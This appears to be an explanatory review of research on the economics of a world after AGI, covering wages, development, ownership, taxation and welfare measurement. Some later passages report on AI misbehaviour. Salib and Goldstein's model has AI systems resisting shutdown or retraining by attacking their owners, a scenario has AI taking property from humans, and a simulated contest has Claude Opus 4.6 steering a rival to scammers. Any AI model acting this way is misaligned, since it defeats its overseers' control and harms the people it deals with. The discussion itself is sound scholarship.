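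*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in rich countries, China, India and the Gulf states. It concludes that three things influence how people fare without work: whether they chose to stop, whether they can get the benefits of work elsewhere, and whether their culture and safety net support them. Volunteering is one alternative to work, and Michelle Jongenelis of the University of Melbourne and colleagues found that as little as an hour a week improved retired Australians' life satisfaction and sense of purpose. Most of this evidence comes from people who had careers first or expected to work again, so it is a weaker guide to how a generation that never expected to have jobs would fare.

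If jobs do people so much good, a government might pay employers to keep workers on. Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider this in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022) and give two reasons for encouraging work: it can benefit other people, for example through social ties or political stability, and workers may undervalue what it does for them. Suppose a job in a garden centre adds $4 an hour to output, the worker values the company and routine at $10 an hour, and the effort costs them $8. They will take the job at a wage of $4 without a subsidy. If they value the company and routine at only $2, they will stay at home. But if their neighbours gain $3 an hour from a friendlier and calmer town, the job is worth $9 an hour in total, against a cost of $8. A subsidy of $2.50 an hour, paid by the neighbours, would leave both them and the worker 50 cents an hour better off.

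These benefits to other people may be large, because much of what people like about work depends on their colleagues being there. In slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek asks whether work should be mandatory and lists the distribution of meaning and agency among his concerns. Mandatory work would conflict with the evidence that choice matters so much to wellbeing. Subsidies for clubs, volunteering and care for children and elderly relatives could preserve some of the same social ties without requiring people to do jobs that machines do better.

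## What happens to countries that own little of the AI economy?

A government can tax AI companies or hand out their shares only if it has some authority over them. The United States and China have that authority, and a few other places, such as Taiwan with its chips, make parts the industry can't do without, but most people live elsewhere. India's position is disputed. Kalash, in *The Abundance Paradox*, expects it to be one of the early leaders, while Patel, interviewing Imas and Trammell in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), grouped it with Nigeria among the countries outside the supply chain. If wages lost their value, those countries would need some other claim on the income from AI.

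### Why poor countries could catch up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A poor country can make its workers far more productive by importing machines and methods that already exist, while a rich country grows only as fast as people invent better technology. Catching up this way also takes schools and working institutions, so many countries have not managed it.

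Suppose two countries have the same technology, but one has 20 times as much capital per worker. In the textbook formula, with a third of income going to capital, each worker in the richer country produces only about 2.7 times as much. An extra machine would add about seven times as much output in the poorer country, so investors have a strong reason to build there, and the gap narrows.

If machines need no workers, output is proportional to the number of machines, and an extra machine adds the same output in any country. The richer country now has 20 times the income, and if both countries save the same share of their income, the ratio stays at 20. Trammell and Patel therefore expect countries' relative incomes to remain roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with.

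Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warned that catch-up growth could stop or reverse. Poor countries' exports rely mostly on cheap labour and natural resources, and AI may reduce the need for both. That would lower the price of what these countries sell relative to what they buy (their terms of trade). In one of the paper's models, rich countries combine imported resources with their own skilled labour. If new technology cut the share of world output earned by resources from 20% to 10%, the exporting countries would lose income unless world output at least doubled.

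When automation hurts some people within a country, its government can tax the winners to compensate them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nothing similar exists between countries, so a whole nation could end up worse off. Restrepo argues that people could always go back to producing without AI, but that would do little for a country that relies on exports to pay for imports. Bangladesh earns about four fifths of its export income from clothing. If it lost those sales to automated factories abroad, it could still sew its own clothes, but it would struggle to pay for imported fuel.

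Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that the effects of AI are very uncertain. They also think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

### The cost of automating ten years late

Poor countries could also fall behind by automating later than rich ones. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay by a grant-maker who works on growth in poor countries, gives the example of a robot that does one worker's job for $50,000 a year. The robot would save money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000. Automation could also come later in poor countries because they pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity and do more of the physical work that AI will probably take over last.

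In the essay's central scenario, rich economies automate fully within 15 years and then grow by 18% a year, while poor ones follow ten years behind. An economy growing at that rate expands about fivefold in a decade, so the delay leaves incomes in poor countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without it. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China.

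These figures depend heavily on the 18% growth rate and the ten-year delay. The delay is a guess based on how earlier technologies spread. The internet reached poor countries about 6 years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks even a fixed delay is optimistic, because many countries have never finished adopting older technologies such as electricity. The few that caught up began by exporting goods made by low-paid workers, and robots could close off that route. The essay's author agrees that the model is probably too optimistic here, but concedes that the argument would matter much less if robots stayed bad at physical work, since poor countries with many young people could then specialise in it.

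### When foreigners own the machines

A country could automate quickly and still gain little if foreigners owned the machines. Growiec and colleagues use ζ for the fraction of a country's capital or AI that foreigners own, so residents receive only 1 − ζ of what it earns. If AI capital earns half of a country's income and foreigners own 80% of that capital, $40 of every $100 goes to owners abroad and residents keep $60. If AI capital came to earn all the income and foreigners still owned 80% of it, residents would keep only $20.

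Some familiar statistics would not reflect this. Gross domestic product counts everything produced inside a country, so it would still be $100. Inequality among residents might even fall, since the largest incomes would go abroad.

Growiec and colleagues treat foreign owners the same as AI systems that keep their own income, but it would be easier to recover some of the money from foreign owners. A 25% tax on the owners' $40 would keep $10 in the country. A government could also seize the machines, as oil states seized foreign companies' assets in the 1970s. However, an oil field keeps producing under a new owner, but a data centre needs new chips every few years, and its former owners' suppliers might refuse to sell them.

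### Cheap AI, cheap imports and scarce minerals

Countries that own no AI could still gain a lot from using it. In an interview with Patel, Imas compared AI to electricity. If the comparison holds, most of the benefit will go to AI's users. If open models stayed six to nine months behind the best ones, a Nigerian company would soon have AGI for the cost of running it. Poor countries also sometimes skip a stage of development. Mobile banking, for example, is more common in Nigeria than in Germany, according to the same interview.

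AI would probably make a country's imports cheaper, but it might also make its exports cheaper. Suppose a country sells $100 worth of clothes and spends the money on foreign machines and medicines. If AI halves the price of clothes and cuts the price of the imports by 80%, the same clothes earn only $50, but that buys what used to cost $250. If the price of clothes falls by 90% instead, they earn $10, which buys what used to cost $50. Poor countries whose exports are easiest to automate are therefore most at risk, even if nearly everything they import gets cheaper.

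Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that AI's effect on a country depends on what is holding that country back. An AI doctor could do a great deal for a country with too few doctors, but much less for one whose clinics have no electricity or medicine.

Countries with energy, land or minerals would have something that AI companies need. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil, not the workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably not exceed 5% for a long time. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

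The Gulf states are unusual because they were rich before the AI boom and have few citizens to share the income. If a data centre earned $10 billion a year and 5% of that went to the host country for its resources, the payment would be about $500 for each of the Emirates' one million or so citizens, but only about $2 for each Nigerian.

Korinek and Stiglitz disagree with Trammell and Patel about how resource prices will change. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to save resources overall, though they note that data centres use a lot of energy. Trammell and Patel think the share of income going to resources could stay low for a long time but eventually approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. A country that sold its mineral rights cheaply now might regret it.

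### What such a country could do

The options differ in whose agreement they need and in when they would pay best.

| Option | Who else has to agree | When it would pay best |
|---|---|---|
| Buy foreign AI shares through a national fund | Nobody, at the start | A few listed companies keep most of the gains |
| Tax AI services where people use them | In practice, the suppliers' home governments | Suppliers make large profits on each sale |
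| Trade energy, land or minerals for money or shares | AI companies, and often Washington | Resources become scarce |
| Join an international sharing scheme | The countries and companies that own AI | The country has little to invest, tax or sell |

A national fund is the simplest way for a country to own part of the AI economy. One suggestion in the June interview was that poor countries should start investing soon, through such a fund or by subsidising their citizens' share purchases. An index of large American companies might not be enough, because it would leave out private AI laboratories and foreign chip makers such as South Korea's SK Hynix.

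Poor countries have little money to invest in shares. Suppose a country with an income of $1,500 per person invests 2% of it, or $30 per person, every year for ten years. With a 10% annual return, the fund grows to about $480 per person, enough to pay out $19 a year at 4%. If AI then made the shares ten times as valuable, the fund could pay about $190 a year, an eighth of the country's present income. That would help, but it wouldn't replace wages. Foreign governments could also freeze the shares, as they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

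The interview left two disagreements about this open. One was whether modest savings would be enough. If machines became productive enough to replace most workers, returns would probably be very high and machine-made goods very cheap, so even small savings would buy a lot. But many poor countries have few savings and invest little of them in the world economy, so they could face a longer period in which wages had fallen and investment returns had not yet made up for the loss.

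The other disagreement was about retraining workers. Investing looks better than training if AGI comes soon, but training is worthwhile if AGI takes decades. Countries with weak schools could do some of both, though they may struggle to train people well.

A country can raise money by taxing AI services even if it owns no AI companies. Korinek and Stiglitz want global rules that allow countries to tax digital transactions within their borders. Much of the burden could fall on local users, though. If competition already forces foreign suppliers to sell at cost, a 20% tax raises the price of a $10 service to $12, and the country has only moved $2 from its people to its government. A supplier with a large profit margin might lower its price to keep customers, and the tax would then capture some of that profit.

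Small countries may also find it hard to keep such taxes. Even Canada, a rich country, agreed in June 2025 to drop its tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Countries with resources can seek more than rent. The Gulf states already use oil wealth to buy into AI. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, and Trammell and Patel remark that the sultan of Oman can get a stake in xAI while ordinary American savers cannot. A poorer country could ask for shares or computing time in exchange for land and power. But advanced American chips need export licences, so the US government can block the deal, and companies can look for a cheaper site elsewhere.

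### Would rich countries share?

The moral case for sharing is easier to make than the political one. *The case for global benefit from AI*, an essay from the DeepMind Institute, argues for spreading AI's benefits globally. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments for doing so: human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge behind every invention, and global economic justice. Some of these may persuade people who reject the others. Someone who thinks inventors deserve their profits, for example, might still accept that AI companies owe something to the many people whose knowledge they built on.

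Proposals differ in whether rich countries would share money or technology. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* covers both, and contrasts the motives of a United Nations advisory body, which emphasised development and self-determination, with those of Trump administration officials, who wanted to spread American AI to counter rivals' influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish deliberate schemes such as the Windfall Clause from the spread of AI through ordinary markets, and describe US-China rivalry as a major influence on who gets AI's benefits.

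Sharing money costs the giver more than sharing technology, but it avoids the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution and technology transfer with stopping the spread of such capabilities. Technology transfer can conflict with that last aim, because a model that helps a country develop its own medicines might also help someone make a biological weapon.

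Rich countries give about 0.3% of their income in aid, or roughly $200 billion a year. If their economies grew tenfold and they kept giving the same share, aid would reach $2 trillion a year, about $370 for each of the 5.4 billion people in poorer countries outside China. Average income in those countries is now about $4,200, so this would be a useful supplement for most people there and would transform the lives of the very poorest. Poorer countries would still be far behind, since people in rich countries would be ten times richer than they are now.

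Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments focused on their own citizens would agree to large transfers. Sharing access to AI is more likely, because it costs less and wins influence. But a country that relied on a foreign model to run its hospitals and tax office would find it hard to defy the government that could switch the model off. Kalash expects such access to become a source of geopolitical leverage, as oil was in the twentieth century. Open models would reduce that leverage, provided the country had its own computers to run them on.

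## Which questions can current models not answer?

Most models of an economy after AGI change what machines can do and leave nearly everything else as it is. Jan Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that this makes most of them irrelevant or misleading.

Kulveit accepts the algebra in economists' models. Economists have to reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and he thinks the hard part is choosing what to keep. Their usual choices worked for earlier technologies, even ones that enthusiasts expected to transform society, but AGI could change things the models leave out, such as who can own property. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to spending two years on the economics of AI without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can.

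Suppose a model leaves out ten questions, any of which could reverse its result, and the economist's unstated answer to each has a 60% chance of being right. Kulveit calculates that all ten would be right only 0.6% of the time. That figure would be 35% if each answer had a 90% chance of being right, and the calculation treats the answers as independent, so it is better as a warning than as an estimate.

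### What the models hold fixed

Trammell and Patel's argument that inequality would keep widening depends on the law protecting fortunes for as long as they grow. Kulveit points out that ownership often amounts to a row in a database, which matters only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. A family with a 1% chance each year of losing everything to a hostile government would have a 61% chance of still being rich after 50 years, but only a 13% chance after 200. Even a small annual risk therefore makes a forecast about the distant future much less reliable than one for the next few decades.

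The risk might also rise with inequality. A reader of Mowshowitz argued that people who feel they have no stake in the existing order stop respecting its property rules, so extreme inequality could limit itself. But AI could make property safer. A commenter on Kulveit's essay cites the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that property rights emerge when their benefits exceed the cost of enforcing them. If AI made monitoring cheaper, owners might defend their property more fiercely.

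Another common assumption is that AI remains a tool. Restrepo treats AI as compute, which has no goals, buys nothing, and is put to its most valuable use. If AI systems did have goals, labour's share of income would probably still fall towards zero, as it does in his model, because that result depends on what machines can do. But the rest of the income might no longer go to people. Growiec and colleagues include a scenario in which AI systems keep what they earn. A guide for researchers, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, cites a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which misaligned AI prevails through evolution.

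Models also tend to take people's tastes as given. At one point in Trammell's example of machine-made and human-made goods, labour receives 52% of spending. If AI-written advertising cut the maximum satisfaction that human-made goods could add from 1 to 0.1, labour's share would fall to about 10%, even with no improvement in machines.

Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI to five-year-olds, whose parents shape much of what they want. Economists already have models of how families pass on tastes, and he wants to know whether anyone is applying them to AGI. Imas told Patel that a preference for human company might last because people who have it are more likely to find a partner. But persuasion can work within hours, much faster than natural selection, which takes generations.

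Finally, current models usually take the government's behavior as given. In Korinek and Lockwood's tax model, the government sets the rate that is best for people and collects the tax, with no donors, rivals or elections to influence it. "We don't have any political economy in any of our models," Imas said of his own work and Trammell's. Acemoglu and colleagues do model a government that can repress people, but they assume that it serves capital owners, so they cannot explain how the owners came to control it.

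### The case for changing one thing at a time

Economists reply that if everything in a model changed at once, nobody could tell what caused the result. Imas uses models to work backwards from an outcome to the conditions it would require. For example, a widely read scenario from the research firm Citrini predicted that AI would put so many white-collar workers out of work that spending would collapse and the economy would shrink. According to Imas, this would require rich owners to reach a point where they wanted nothing more, and also to decline to invest the money they didn't spend, even though machines could turn it into more output. He finds this very unlikely. His exercise doesn't rule out mass unemployment, but it gives reason to doubt that spending would collapse as a result.

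Imas is more sceptical of forecasts. David Ricardo foresaw around 1820 that machines would take over the jobs of his day. He didn't foresee what people would do with the money they saved as goods became cheaper, so he would be surprised by how many people have jobs now.

Kulveit accepts part of this defence. He thinks a narrow model is sound if its author clearly marks where it stops applying, but he objects when summaries and social media posts repeat the conclusion without the conditions.

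One commenter asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusions would fail if AI systems consumed goods or influenced people's preferences. Predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labour share seemed to hold in both cases. Kulveit pointed to a list of hidden assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay. The commenter thought they mostly came down to two, that AI stays aligned and that institutions survive, and considered a disclaimer enough to cover them.

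Kulveit replied that it also matters whom the AI is aligned with. Suppose a wealthy donor sets up a foundation to advance science. AI systems run it entirely, and it keeps its inventions and reinvests its income. The AI systems do exactly what the donor asked, but nobody receives the income or has any say in how the foundation spends it. If there were enough foundations like this, people could end up owning almost nothing even if every AI system followed its instructions.

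The commenter is right about growth and the labour share, and Kulveit is right about who ends up with the money. Models that hold institutions fixed can therefore be useful for estimating what an automated economy could produce, but they are much less useful for predicting who would benefit.

Career incentives may explain why there aren't more ambitious models. An economist who helped develop the hardware-software framework commented that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish. Kulveit asks only that economists state whether the AIs in their models are agents, whether they consume goods or own capital, and what system of government the model assumes.

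### What if AI systems could own property?

Today the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violent conflict more likely. They would give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have.

One model concerns AI systems that have goals of their own, can plan strategically and are at least moderately powerful. The owner of such a system wants to switch it off or retrain it, and the system wants to prevent that. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

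A promise not to switch AI systems off would not reliably solve this. It helps the AI systems only at people's expense, so they would expect people to break it once keeping it harmed them too much. Small changes in the payoffs can also make such a deal impossible. If a surprise attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

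Humans and an AI could both gain from trade. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both have more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either would gain from a surprise attack. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack, because they might not survive a breach.

Salib and Goldstein leave out that people and AIs may value future gains less than present ones, and say that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed to make attacking the worse choice. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than the gain from attacking. More frequent trade would fix this, and about 70 trades a year are enough if both sides discount the future by 4% a year.

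A more serious problem is whether people would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work worth buying. Kulveit objects that an AI, unlike a person, can take on another job without giving one up, because it can start another copy of itself. Hiring a person then saves only the cost of running that copy, which might be thousands of times less than today's minimum wage. If the gain from each trade fell from 3 to 0.003, it would take 1,000 times as many trades to make peace worthwhile.

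Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would do little good if people's comparative advantage ran out. They also note that cooperation depends on the number of trades being open-ended. If both sides knew when human work would lose its value, each would have a reason to attack just before then and, expecting the other to do the same, a reason to attack even earlier.

Peace would not guarantee people a good share either. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. But suppose the AI had a 95% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1%. The AI could expect 94% from fighting and people about 5%, so a peaceful deal might leave people with only 5% or 6%.

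Critics worry that AI systems would use property rights to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with possessions has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. They would also make the rights conditional on good behaviour and would not grant AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits are sensible, but conflict between people and AI would be dangerous only if people had already lost control over AI, and enforcing the limits would require much of that control.

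Guive Assadi has also argued for AI property rights, and he discusses his case with Filan (2026) in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Supporters hope AI systems with a stake in the legal system would want to protect it. But British settlers in Tasmania had property law among themselves and still took the land of the Aboriginal people. Mowshowitz similarly expects AI systems could respect one another's property while taking property from humans.

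Part of Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade promotes peace is that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. Each group had something the other wanted, and neither could easily do without the other. This evidence makes the case for AI rights plausible while people and AI systems still need each other, but it provides little support for that case at a time when AI systems no longer need people.

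### Taxes, ownership and power in one model

Economists often separate the question of how to increase total output from the question of how to distribute it. One basis for this is the second welfare theorem, which holds that, under ideal conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting markets work. But according to the guide for researchers, people who become powerful through AI might use that power to resist redistribution. A country that put off redistribution until after the economy had grown could therefore lose the ability to carry it out.

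Each of the main models covers only part of this process. Trammell and Patel let ownership change but hold government fixed, while Acemoglu and colleagues let the government choose its policies but hold the division between owners and workers fixed.

Combining them is hard partly because the answer could depend on a relationship that nobody has measured well. Suppose a 4% wealth tax would hold the richest 1%'s share of wealth constant, but their share then rises slightly. If voters respond by demanding a higher tax, the share falls back. If the rich use their extra money to get the tax cut, their share rises further and they can push for another cut. A model could produce either outcome, depending on how the economist building it assumes politicians respond.

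Researchers could help to settle this by tracking whether the owners who gained the most from the sudden rise in AI shares spent more on lobbying and campaigns, and whether tax laws then changed in their favour. Comparing countries with strict and loose rules on campaign money would help separate the effect of wealth from other influences.

### Would a slow transition be worse?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the transition to transformative AI as one of nine Grand Challenges. Korinek and Suh simulate how the speed of automation affects wages, but governments would also respond differently to fast and slow changes.

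Imas thinks a slow loss of good jobs could be among the worst outcomes politically. American telephone companies automated their operators' work from roughly 1920 to 1940. Most operators found other jobs, but at lower pay, and it never felt like an emergency. By contrast, when unemployment jumped in 2020, governments sent out money within weeks.

Suppose voters demand a large programme only if unemployment rises by at least 3 percentage points in a year. If AI displaced 30% of workers over five years and none found new jobs, unemployment would rise by 6 points a year and voters would demand the programme. If the same displacement took 20 years, unemployment would rise by only 1.5 points a year, and voters might never demand it, even though just as many people had lost their jobs.

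Patel raised the worry that AI could replace many workers without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thinks this could happen only in a narrow range of cases, because technology able to replace that many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly. But he has no model of whether governments would share the gains.

It is also unclear whether rules written during the transition would last. The United States still has the Social Security system it created in 1935, but its pandemic payments ended quickly. Alaska has kept its fund but not its dividend formula. A useful dataset would cover hundreds of such programmes and record how each began, whether its beneficiaries were still working, and how hard it was to repeal.

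Better data on jobs would help detect a slow transition. Imas complains that O*NET, the main American database of what each job involves, is rarely updated and of poor quality. Tracking workers from job to job would reveal falls in pay that the unemployment rate misses.

### Promises to people with nothing to withhold

Salib and Goldstein's argument about promises to AI also applies to promises to people, if people become the weaker side. They doubt that a promise is credible if the stronger side only loses by keeping it. After AGI, a basic income could be such a promise, since the owners of machines would pay for it and might get nothing in return. Governments do protect the property of foreign companies, which cannot vote, but Salib and Goldstein explain this by the value of trading with them.

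Trammell and Ho suggest that owners might punish one another for not paying. But according to the folk theorem, a result in game theory, almost any arrangement can last if the same parties expect to deal with one another indefinitely, care enough about the future, and each do better than they would if the others tried to punish them. Generous transfers could therefore be stable, but so could a society with no transfers. Which outcome a society reached might depend on its history, its laws or its ideas of fairness, which economists find much harder to model.

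No past society offers a direct test, because none has had a majority that the economy could do without. The closest evidence may come from groups that can't work. Pensioners can vote, whereas refugees waiting for permission to work generally can't. Researchers could compare what happened to spending on each group in recessions, when budgets were tight. If governments protected only pensioners, that would suggest transfers after AGI depend on elections continuing to matter. If they protected both groups, people's sense of obligation might matter more than it does in most models.

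### How many firms would there be?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, and Imas and colleagues describe conditions under which one firm would supply nearly everything. The firms in both studies can be counted in the usual way, but Kulveit points out that it is not obvious how to count AI systems that can copy themselves or merge.

Economists use the number of competitors to predict prices. In a textbook model where demand falls by 2% for each 1% rise in price, profit makes up half of a monopolist's price. With ten equal rivals, profit makes up only 5% of the price. If all ten used copies of one AI to set prices, and the copies acted together, customers might pay the monopoly price.

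Economists need a measure of how independently firms make decisions. Regulators could record which AI model each company uses to set prices and check whether rivals using the same model change their prices together after the supplier updates it.

The cost of dealing with strangers is also uncertain. Kulveit suggests that AI could make market transactions nearly frictionless, but a commenter thinks fraud could make them more expensive. The commenter describes a simulated contest between AI agents running vending machines. When a rival asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend suppliers, Claude gave it the contact details of scammers. If agents often behaved like this, buyers might prefer to deal with a few large companies they already trusted.

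### Measuring welfare when most goods are new

GDP counts what people pay. If a new drug costs $100 and a patient would have paid $50,000 for it, GDP rises by $100 and leaves out $49,900 of benefit. Economists can estimate the missing part, but they have to guess what people would have paid for something that nobody could buy before. The guess matters little when only a few products are new each year, but it would determine most of the result if most products were new.

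Even the growth rate could become ambiguous. Trammell gives the example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. If the value of each robot in ballet tickets falls to a hundredth of what it was over that year, the owner's wealth grows 100-fold measured in robots but not at all measured in ballet tickets. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends on how much weight economists give to things that machines can make in huge numbers.

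AI systems with their own goals would complicate the accounts further. In their interview, Patel asked how GDP would count a self-copying space probe, and Trammell replied that it would depend on whether statisticians treated the probe as a person who owns itself. Regular surveys of what people would pay for new products, and for human-made versions of old ones, would improve estimates of human welfare. But surveys cannot settle whether an AI's spending should count, or whether to judge people's lives by the tastes they had before AI influenced them.

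In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program tries to base economic value on human flourishing instead of price. Ruan defines the value of something as how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition accounts for who benefits and for environmental limits. Prices, profits and GDP remain as partial signals of value.

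The theory also sets minimum levels, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for falling below one. Suppose a country scores policies out of ten on health, income and control over one's own life, with a minimum of 4 on each. One policy scores 9, 9 and 3, and another scores 5 on all three. Ruan's approach would reject the first policy, despite its higher average, because its score for control is below the minimum.

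This makes explicit a choice that GDP leaves hidden. But it is a moral position about what should count, so data cannot disprove it. Ruan offers seven propositions on subjects such as prices, work and ownership, but leaves formal models and calibration for later. The theory does not yet add a testable claim about how an economy would behave after AGI.

Ruan argues that people's choices are a poor guide to their wellbeing when AI systems have helped to shape their wants. Part of this claim could be tested. Researchers could randomly give some people an AI assistant that recommends products and others one that does not. If the first group bought more but was no more satisfied a year later, that would support Ruan. If their satisfaction rose along with their spending, the older practice of judging welfare by what people buy would look more reliable.
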